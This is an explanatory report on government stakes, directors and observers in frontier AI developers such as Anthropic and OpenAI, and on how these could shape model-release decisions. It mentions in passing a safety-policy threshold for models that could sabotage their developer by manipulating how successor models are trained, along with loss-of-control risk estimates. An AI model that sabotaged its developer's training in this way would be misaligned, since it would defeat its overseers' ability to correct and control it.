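# Government Seats Inside Frontier AI Developers and Their Effect on Safety Decisions

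## What a government seat is and who makes safety decisions in AI companies

A government seat is a formal place for the state in a company's governance. It can be a vote, a veto, a director, an observer or a political committee. States have held such seats in banks, carmakers and other industrial companies for decades. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments usually deal with these developers from outside, by passing laws, running tests or buying their products.

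Government seats are still rare in AI companies, though interest grew in 2026. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, describes the situation in August of that year. President Trump had reportedly discussed federal stakes with the industry but had not published details, and a Senate bill would move half the equity of certain AI companies into a public fund. Britain had launched a £500 million fund for domestic start-ups. The Chinese government had been investing in AI firms for more than a decade, often in return for rights over company decisions.

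A safety decision is a decision about whether to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI system, based on the harm it could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the company building it will withhold it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because it must. A government seat might make a company more or less willing to withhold a model.

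### Forms of state presence

The forms below are listed in order of increasing power over what a company does. A resident inspector is similar to a government seat but is not strictly one, because the inspector works for a regulator and has no part in running the company.

| Form | What the holder can learn | What the holder can propose | What the holder can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | What every investor learns, plus anything the purchase contract adds | Nothing formally | Nothing, apart from rare matters on which the law gives all shareholders a vote |
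| Board observer: attends meetings and receives papers | Board papers and discussion, except sessions that the company closes | Ideas in discussion, but no motions | Nothing |
| Resident inspector: a regulator's employee, full-time on site | Daily operations, records and what staff mention in passing | Corrections, through the regulator | Nothing personally; the regulator may be able to order a stop |
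| Golden share: often a single share, with a veto over listed decisions | Often little beyond notice of those decisions | Nothing | Any decision on the list, whatever the share is worth |
| Minority of directors, with votes | All board papers, and answers from managers | Motions and agenda items | Nothing alone, unless the charter adds a veto |
| Half or more of the board | The same, plus any report the board commissions | Anything, including a new chief executive | Anything that needs a board vote |

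A government seat with more power does not always come with more information. An inspector who is on site every day may see a bad test result the day it comes in, while the holder of a golden share, which carries a veto over a list of company decisions, may hear nothing until the company proposes one of them. Lawyers write that list in advance, and if they had only factory closures and foreign takeovers in mind, it will not include the release of a dangerous model.

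A state that can veto releases can block a model's release but cannot force it, unless it trades its consent on some other matter for the release. A state with a board majority can do both, so it could order the release of a model that the company's safety team wanted to stop. With exactly half the seats, a state can block a release but not order one, though this depends on who breaks ties.

Private parties at Anthropic already hold positions close to two of these. Amazon and Google own shares with full economic rights but almost no votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, resembles a resident inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments. METR can report a danger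 but cannot order anyone to stop, because it has no regulator's backing.

### How a company decides to release a model

A release decision usually starts well below the board, with the safety team testing the new model for dangerous abilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is whether a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns models that could sabotage the company using them, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors.

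Staff then compare the results with the company's written safety policy, which lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and the protections each requires. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses the risks of a release and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a stand-in then decides whether to approve it, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can still halt the release.

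It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy, and every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report explaining why it continues to develop and deploy its models. Under the February 2026 version of the policy, the board must approve that report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already create. Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability, which they presented as an easy improvement that Anthropic had passed up. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for leaving such decisions to the board.

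The same revision removed Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. In April, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It did so on November 30, halting the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the pause in an essay. The announcement does not establish who inside the company made the decision, but it suggests that the chief executive still has a large role in such decisions.

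Public release is also a late point to step in. Companies use new models internally first, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate review before internal use begins. A government representative whose rights begin at public release would miss that review.

A director or a golden share gives the state a role at the top of the company, but many release decisions may never reach that level. The seat can affect those decisions only if the safety policy requires them to go there, or if the state's representative knows enough to ask for them.

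### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic has no government seat, but its share structure separates control from money, as a golden share does. The terms became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of October 26, the prospectus for its November 19 stock market listing.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not think this was enough, because the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public.

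It therefore created a trust with places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to enrich beneficiaries. The trust holds one share, without economic rights, that lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another share, also without economic rights, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg writes that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, and that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement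 for 90 days.

The trust has four board seats to the others' three, but its majority is weaker in practice. In early October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's seats was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the corporate charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees, who have a special class of voting shares, side with them. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called the reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

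The trustees are now better informed. They receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Since April 2026 the safety policy has also entitled them to regular briefings, and they may request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In the marginal-risk case, they must approve the report themselves. Otherwise they influence decisions mainly through the directors they elect, who may not agree with them.

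Some trustees have government experience. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain. Their past roles do not make theirs government seats, because trustees elect their own successors and no public body appointed either man or can recall him.

A board may also be unable to enforce a decision that it has the legal power to make. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so the episode doesn't test whether a safety veto would hold, but it does show how quickly a board can be forced to reverse a decision.

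### Duties, principals and conflicts

Under American company law, a government-appointed director has the same fiduciary duty as any other director, which is to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. A director who steers a chip contract to a firm she secretly owns, for example, breaches that duty. In a public benefit corporation, the duty includes the balancing described above, which gives a government-appointed director more room to vote for a costly delay.

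Economists describe shareholders and managers as principals and agents. An agent is supposed to act on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a body. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder knows more about the work than the homeowner does and may want different things. Managers are in much the same position towards shareholders.

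A government-appointed director answers to more than one principal, which creates a multiple-principal problem when they want different things. Suppose that shareholders want a model on sale by spring, the defence ministry wants it immediately and without restrictions, and the safety agency wants three more months of tests. The director cannot satisfy them all. She can also defend almost any vote by pointing to one of them, which makes it hard to hold her to account.

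The state itself has an owner-regulator conflict when it profits from a company and also enforces safety rules against it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies a total value of very roughly $1.2 trillion. A treasury that owned a tenth of Anthropic would lose some $6 billion if its own safety agency withdrew a model and the shares fell by 5%. In the United States, one department could hold both roles. The Congressional Research Service lists the Commerce Department among the agencies that make investments and similar deals with private firms, and the department also houses CAISSI, the federal centre for testing advanced AI (called CAISI until autumn 2026).

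### Three claims and five questions

Supporters of government seats expect them to improve risk management. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while the public bears the remaining losses from a catastrophe, so a director who represents the public has a reason other directors lack to press for caution.

Opponents reply that the state is a new principal with its own aims. It may want jobs in a particular region, a military lead over a rival or a high share price before an election, and any of these can be a reason to release a model sooner.

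The remaining claim is that a government presence makes employees further down the company less willing to object. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the safety policy, and the company shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who hold its regular clearance. These arrangements work only if employees speak up. An engineer might keep quiet if opposing a release means opposing the government, or might assume that the official in the boardroom has already checked it.

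All of these could be true of the same company. A seat might tighten protection against foreign theft of a model, which security officials care about, and also hurry a military version past its tests. Separating the effects means putting the same questions to every case:

- What could the government's representative learn, and how early?
- What could the representative block, or force through?
- To whom did the representative answer, and who could dismiss them?
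- Did the outside regulator stay independent, and did it still act against the company when it had cause?
- What happened to safety, compared with what would probably have happened without the seat?

### Why other industries matter

The AI cases are too few and too recent to answer the last question, and they are barely enough to answer the others. Steel, cars, banking, air traffic control and nuclear power have longer histories of golden shares, state directors and resident inspectors, and those histories include accidents, losses and changes of government.

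AI differs from industries such as nuclear power in three ways that affect the comparison. First, a nuclear inspector can check a valve against a specification, whereas Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which protections will then suffice. Second, safety rules change faster in AI. Anthropic issued five versions of that policy between February and July 2026, so a state director who attends quarterly meetings could easily be working from an old one. Third, closing an unsafe reactor removes the danger from that reactor, but if one AI developer holds back while its competitors continue, the total risk may hardly fall, and Anthropic argues that it could rise.

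So the older record should be a better guide to some questions than to others. How much managers tell a state appointee, whether the appointee defers to the minister, and whether a regulator goes easy on a company the state partly owns all depend on incentives that look much the same in a bank and an AI laboratory. Safety outcomes depend far more on the technology. A steady fall in minor incidents at a power plant with a resident inspector is decent evidence about inspectors at power plants, but much weaker evidence about a rare disaster from a kind of system that nobody has run before.

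## US proposals for federal shares and directors in AI companies

The most far-reaching US proposal for government seats on AI company boards is a tax bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on June 18, 2026. It would give the federal government half of every large AI company and let it place directors on the board. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a much smaller stake, 5%, and President Trump has said he might take one. The closest existing model is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government owns about a tenth of the shares but has no director.

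### Half of every class of share

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), a U.S. Senate bill, would impose an excise tax that companies pay in shares instead of money. The tax would apply to any company with receipts above $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Chipmakers and cloud providers would therefore owe it along with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

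The shares must be newly issued. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Founders with 50.1% of the votes would drop to about 25%.

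The tax would also apply to later share issues, including shares for employees, so a company that paid an engineer in ten new shares would owe the Treasury ten more. Under the bill's text, the government's stake could rise above 50%, although the critique describes it as permanently fixed at that level. If the company with 200 shares bought back ten from private investors, the Treasury's 100 shares would make up 52.6% of the remaining 190. A company that initially handed over too few shares would face a penalty that raised the Treasury's stake to 60% or more. In both cases the government would go from half the votes to a majority.

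Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. After the split, the AI company could not share a director or officer with any organisation that is not itself a large AI company, and no organisation with another business could hold it. Read literally, these rules could disrupt a safety arrangement at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, could probably no longer share directors with the OpenAI company. The bill also leaves unclear whether a nonprofit with other activities could keep holding the company.

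### Would half the votes elect half the board?

The bill instructs the fund's managers to fill as many board seats as the fund's shares allow. It does not specify the number of seats, which depends on each company's voting rules.

In a contested election at most large American companies, shareholders can cast one vote per share for each seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. A fund with 50% of the votes would therefore win every seat unless all the other shareholders voted for the same rivals. If they did, the vote would tie and the fund would elect no one, because under Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, the sitting directors would stay until someone replaced them. Half the votes would reliably elect about half the board only under cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. Few large companies use that system.

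The bill would give the Treasury half of each class of Anthropic's shares. Two of those classes consist of a single share each, one held by the founders and the other by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The bill counts any stock as an equity interest, even if it has no economic value, and overrides charter limits on the number of shares. The Treasury would therefore receive a second founders' share and a second trust share.

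If the charter gives 50.1% of the general votes to the founders' class as a whole, the founders would fall to 25.05%, the public shareholders would fall from 49.9% to 24.95%, and the fund would hold the remaining 50%. If the charter gives 50.1% to each founders' share, two such shares would carry 100.2% of the votes, so the charter would have to change.

The trust would be worse off, because with one share each, neither the trustees nor the government could elect any of its four directors without the other's agreement. The trustees would lose their power to choose a majority of the board alone. The bill has no rule for breaking a tie, so a clause probably written for ordinary shares could leave the trust unable to fill its seats.

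### The commission and its directors

A new seven-member body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, choosing each from a list. The Senate majority leader would provide the lists for the chair, a labour representative, an AI specialist and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would provide the lists for the vice-chair, an experienced fund manager and a privacy specialist.

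Minority leaders submit none of these lists, although *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the names on them as bipartisan. For five of the seven seats, the bill only requires the majority leader or Speaker to consult a committee's chair and its senior minority member. The minority's main protection is a rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party.

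Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, so a disagreement over a model release would not be enough. That protection may not hold, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing such limits on the president since 2020.

The commission would choose the fund's directors, who must advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill makes advancing these goals a proper purpose "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". It also overrides directors' duty to balance interests at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. Nobody could sue a director or challenge a board decision for advancing the goals, so a director could vote to hold back a profitable model for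 six months to protect public safety without fearing a shareholder lawsuit.

But the bill does not rank the five goals. If a company is short of money and its new model has only narrowly passed a test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons, a release would serve solvency and perhaps jobs, while a delay would serve public safety. The fund's director could defend either vote, and the immunity would cover both. This is the multiple-principal problem again, except that the competing demands would be in the director's own instructions.

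It is also unclear who could dismiss such a director, because the bill sets no term or recall procedure. Delaware law generally requires a majority of the votes to remove a director early, and a commission with exactly half the votes would fall just short.

### What the directors would learn

The bill gives the fund's directors no special right to safety information. It does not require companies to show them test results or incident reports, or to warn them of a coming release. It also contains no whistleblower protections and no channel for employees to reach a federal director.

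Directors have broad rights under Delaware law to inspect a company's records, so a director who asked for a test result should get it, but she would first have to know that the test existed. Many release decisions never reach the board, and the fund's directors, with only half the seats, could not require that they do without support from at least one other director.

The bill's only confidentiality provision exempts "material nonpublic information", roughly facts that investors would care about and don't yet have, from an annual public report. The bill does not settle whether a director may share a worrying test result with the commission or with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. If directors can't share such results, the government as a whole learns little from their presence, but letting them do so gives managers a reason to keep bad news out of board papers.

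The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter. Those votes would mostly concern directors, executive pay and mergers, since shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model. The annual report should fill that gap by describing positions taken in the boardroom, but it covers the positions of commissioners who serve on a company's board, and another clause bars commissioners from those boards. Congress could easily correct this drafting mistake. As the text stands, though, the public might never find out how the government's directors voted on a dangerous model.

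### Smaller stakes and no seats

The idea of a federal stake was already circulating when Sanders introduced his bill. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported it on June 5, and by June 22 Trump was describing stakes as a way to make the American people rich, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's discussions on July 2. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), they came amid scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and whether ordinary Americans would benefit from the industry's huge valuations. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes Altman's idea as a plan for the leading developers, including OpenAI, to give 5% each.

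No published terms specify whether OpenAI's shares would carry votes or the right to appoint a director or an observer. Even with full voting rights, a 5% stake would rarely decide a shareholder vote on its own.

Anthropic has supported a public fund without offering a stake in itself. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill quote Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior" and spread AI wealth more fairly. They also quote OpenAI's proposal for a fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Sanders presents both as industry support for giving the public a say, but the OpenAI passage is only about sharing wealth. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company.

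In an interview with TIME on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, and he repeated his opposition to AI regulation. He was describing an investment, and nothing in these remarks suggests that he would use a stake to slow a release.

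Intel's agreement with the US government is the obvious model for such a deal. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government agreed to pay the company $8.9 billion, with $5.7 billion from accelerated grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chips. In return, the Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares, about a tenth of the company. Intel called this passive ownership, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that the deal made the government Intel's largest single shareholder.

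The Commerce Department's shares in Intel are ordinary voting shares, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described them as non-voting. The department has promised to vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It may vote as it likes on a breach of the deal, on anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to honour the deal, and on anything that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could be broad, and might cover, for example, a shareholder proposal to stop military work.

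On all other matters, the government's votes strengthen the existing board. Intel warned its other shareholders that they would have less influence over the choice of directors. If an AI company had the same deal, worried investors would find it harder to change the company. If they proposed a safety measure that the board opposed, the government would normally have to vote against it.

The warrants in the Intel deal might be more useful for safety than the rest of it. They let the government buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This makes one specific decision expensive without giving the government a veto or a board seat. In principle, a similar warrant could discourage an AI developer from abolishing its safety committee. It would work only for events that lawyers can define in advance, and the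 decision to release a risky model is hard to define that way.

| | S. 4825 | OpenAI's reported 5% | Trump's remarks | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal share | Half of each class | 5% | Unspecified | About 10% |
| Votes | The commission decides | No published terms | Unspecified | With the board, apart from three exceptions |
| Directors | As many as the votes allow | No published terms | Unspecified | None |
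| Special access to safety information | None | No published terms | Unspecified | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not law | No deal announced | "I might" | In force, with a court challenge pending |

### The railroad and satellite directors

The question of whom a government-appointed director serves is much older than AI. The government lent bonds and gave land to the Union Pacific Railroad, and the 1862 law that chartered the company let the president appoint two of its directors. An 1864 amendment raised the number to five out of twenty. The government directors had stronger rights to information than S. 4825 would provide. At least one sat on every committee. They had to inspect the line as often as necessary, answer the interior secretary's questions, and report anything his department should know.

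Union Pacific's government directors failed to prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal. Railroad insiders also controlled Crédit Mobilier, a construction company that charged the railroad inflated prices. One of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress. The scheme became a national scandal only after the New York Sun exposed it in 1872. One of the government directors, Congressman James Brooks of New York, had obtained shares through his son-in-law, and the House censured him in 1873.

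Congress tried again in 1962 with Comsat, a private company it created to develop satellite communications. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors. The law covered their appointment and terms but gave them no separate duties and no official to report to. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, wrote about them in a 1965 Harvard Law Review article. If they owed the company the same loyalty as the other directors, they risked breaching their duty whenever they put the public first, but if they never did so, it was hard to see why the president had appointed them.

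S. 4825 would address the Comsat problem directly by giving its directors public goals and legal protection for pursuing them. It would do much less about the Union Pacific problem. The bill bars commissioners, their spouses and their dependents from owning shares in AI companies, but it doesn't bar the directors the commission selects. A government director could therefore legally profit from shares in the company on whose board they sit, unless the commission made a stricter rule.

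### Does ownership give the public control?

Sanders argues that the American people must be able to slow AI down, and his office expects the commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions. A regulator that owns no shares could also order a company to stop, but it usually has to show that the company has broken a rule, and nobody can yet write precise rules for when a model is too dangerous to release. A director can vote against a release because the evidence worries her. This discretion seems to me a real advantage of a seat, though it depends on the evidence reaching her and on who appointed her. A commission that wanted faster releases could use the same discretion to support them.

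It would also have a financial reason to want them. Sanders's office estimated that, at June 2026 valuations, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A lasting 20% fall in AI share prices would cut each person's payment by roughly $200 a year. His office says that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but voters would notice a smaller payment, so a safety vote that depressed share prices could quickly become unpopular.

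Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes a similar objection and recommends keeping the sharing of wealth separate from the control of companies. Its main example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has large holdings in oil companies. The essay argues that these holdings have not made the companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the Norwegian government's own climate action. It also criticizes American public pension funds, arguing that their duty to earn money overwhelms their other aims. The pension comparison is weaker here because S. 4825 expressly lets its directors put public goals ahead of profit. The comparison with Norway still applies, since citizens would receive dividends whatever the directors' legal duties were. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026)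 respond that critics of federal stakes overlook the civic benefits. Those benefits could justify public ownership on other grounds, but they do not remove the incentive to protect the share price.

### Retaliation and capture

The American Action Forum also worries that directors whom the government does not choose might change their votes because they fear retaliation against the company. The Intel case offers some evidence of this. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes documents from a shareholder's lawsuit, which WIRED first reported. In August 2025 a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that they could refuse but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. The board's minutes record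 that it found the proposed economic terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later.

Earlier that month, Trump had publicly called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls what followed extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The quotations come from Intel's notes and summaries. No court has yet ruled on either account.

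The government applied this pressure before it owned any Intel shares, so it does not need a stake to do so. A president already has plenty of influence through contracts, export permissions and public attacks. But a federal director could make the pressure more effective. Other board members would know that an official was watching how each of them voted, and they could not easily tell the director's personal view from the administration's.

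Companies could also use a government director to influence the government. The American Action Forum suggests that they could lobby through the director for barriers against new competitors or gain an advantage in winning contracts. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. That motive is speculative, but a federal stake would create a conflict of interest with or without it. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares, and if it held a similar stake in OpenAI, its role as an owner would conflict with its role as a regulator, because CAISI is part of the department.

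### One shareholder in every competitor

Economists worry more generally about common ownership, in which one investor has large stakes in competing companies. If a fund owns half of each of two AI developers and one takes a customer from the other, the fund gains roughly as much as it loses. It therefore has little reason to encourage either company to compete hard, so prices could rise and improvements could slow.

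Index funds own shares in most large listed competitors, so the American Action Forum goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal. The law it cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, generally forbids the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The commission could choose different people for each board, but US antitrust officials have argued that one organisation may still break the rule by placing different representatives on rival boards.

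Common ownership could help safety by easing Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. A shareholder that owned half of every American developer would gain little from any one of them winning the race, and it could press all of them to pause together, though it would have no such power over foreign developers.

S. 4825 appears to forbid this. The commission may not use its votes or governance rights in a way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, the competitive conduct of rival AI companies. When a company releases a model is part of how it competes, so the commission would probably break the rule if it asked its directors at three companies to support the same three-month delay. The critique raises the question of how anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same goals. The ban would take away the commission's best tool for slowing a race between companies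 if it works, and would leave the concern about competition unresolved if it doesn't. Congress could write an exception for joint safety measures, but the bill contains none.

### Courts and Congress

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. One likely argument is that the government would be taking private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers whom the government had required to hand over part of their crop. The government could answer that S. 4825 is a tax and that existing shareholders would keep all their shares. Shareholders would reply that each share would represent half as much of the company. Challengers might also call the transfer a direct tax, which the Constitution generally requires Congress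 to divide among the states by population. The federal directors' seats depend entirely on the shares, so a ruling against the transfer would also remove the directors.

The challenge to the Intel deal is further along. Paisner filed it in federal court in Delaware on April 10, 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), and a judge is due to hear it on December 10. A ruling could clarify how much pressure the government may put on a board when it asks for shares.

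Federal ownership is spreading in other industries. Klaassen counted federal stakes in 40 companies by November, including in chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Wu writes in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) that the federal government has decided it wants a stake in AI too, but the administration had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. If Congress does not pass S. 4825 before the current session of Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

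## Officials in the oversight of OpenAI and other US developers

A federal adviser helps oversee OpenAI's safety decisions, though the government owns no shares in the company. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He would also attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. His position is the closest thing in the United States to a government seat in a frontier AI developer, but it isn't one, because he was chosen by OpenAI rather than the government.

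### An adviser with two posts

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off, and then evaluated frontier models for the government.

News reports disagree about whether he kept his federal job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes the job in the past tense and says he has a seat on both OpenAI boards. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), from South Korea's Financial News, describes him as leaving the centre but still advising a safety office in the Commerce Department. The Foundation's announcement shows that he kept the job and is a director of the nonprofit only. It states that he "is" an adviser at the centre, and a footnote gives the terms of his recusal in that role,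 which he would not need if he had left.

Under those terms, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This must refer to his government work, since he couldn't serve as an OpenAI director without taking part in OpenAI matters. The ban on evaluations covers every developer, so he can't test a model from Anthropic or Google for the government while he helps oversee their competitor.

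The recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it has drawbacks. CAISSI can no longer assign one of its best-known evaluators to evaluations. His colleagues are not recused, and they may have to judge a model that his committee has already cleared. The arrangement also does little to inform the government, because nothing in the announcement lets him tell CAISSI what he learns at OpenAI, and he takes no part in CAISSI's work on the company.

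He handled a similar conflict differently in 2024. According to Financial News, he left the body that oversees Anthropic when he joined the government centre.

### Why it matters who chose him

A minister who appoints a director can usually brief that director, ask for reports and choose someone else next time. The Commerce Department has no published right to do any of this with Christiano's seat. It could end his advisory job if the administration became unhappy with him, but he would stay on the committee. His legal duties as a director are to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit.

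So OpenAI gains his expertise, but he doesn't represent the public. He can't commit the government to anything, and voters can't hold the government responsible for how he votes. Because the Foundation's board decides how long to keep him, he is more independent of the administration than a state appointee would be, but less independent of OpenAI.

Financial News reports criticism that AI companies are hiring officials to influence regulation. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, joined OpenAI in July, and Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, as a director in February. The usual worry is that officials go easy on a company that might hire them later. Christiano's recusal prevents him from favouring OpenAI from inside CAISSI, but it doesn't stop colleagues who might want a similar post from doing so.

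Christiano's published views make him an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining the board neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. These statements would make it awkward for him to approve a model he thought dangerous, though he is only one member of the committee.

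### What the committee can stop

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired OpenAI's four-member safety committee when O'Brien (2025) interviewed him for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The other three members also sat on the company's board. One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command. Altman had left the committee in 2024.

The committee's clearest power is to halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It can also ask for a milder measure, such as a delay until the company adds a particular safeguard. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement covers the development of models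 as well as their deployment, so in principle the committee could intervene during training.

It is unclear how far the approval right extends in practice, including whether it covers restarting a training run after an accident. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions", and OpenAI has not published the contract.

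OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, adds to the uncertainty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI last updated the policy in April 2025. The policy therefore omits the terms the attorneys general negotiated, under which the committee can require safeguards or stop a release. That power is less useful if the procedure staff follow doesn't mention it.

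### What it has done about releases

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever held up a release. He said more in 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its questions and requests for data had delayed a model before the final review. He said the committee had met no pushback.

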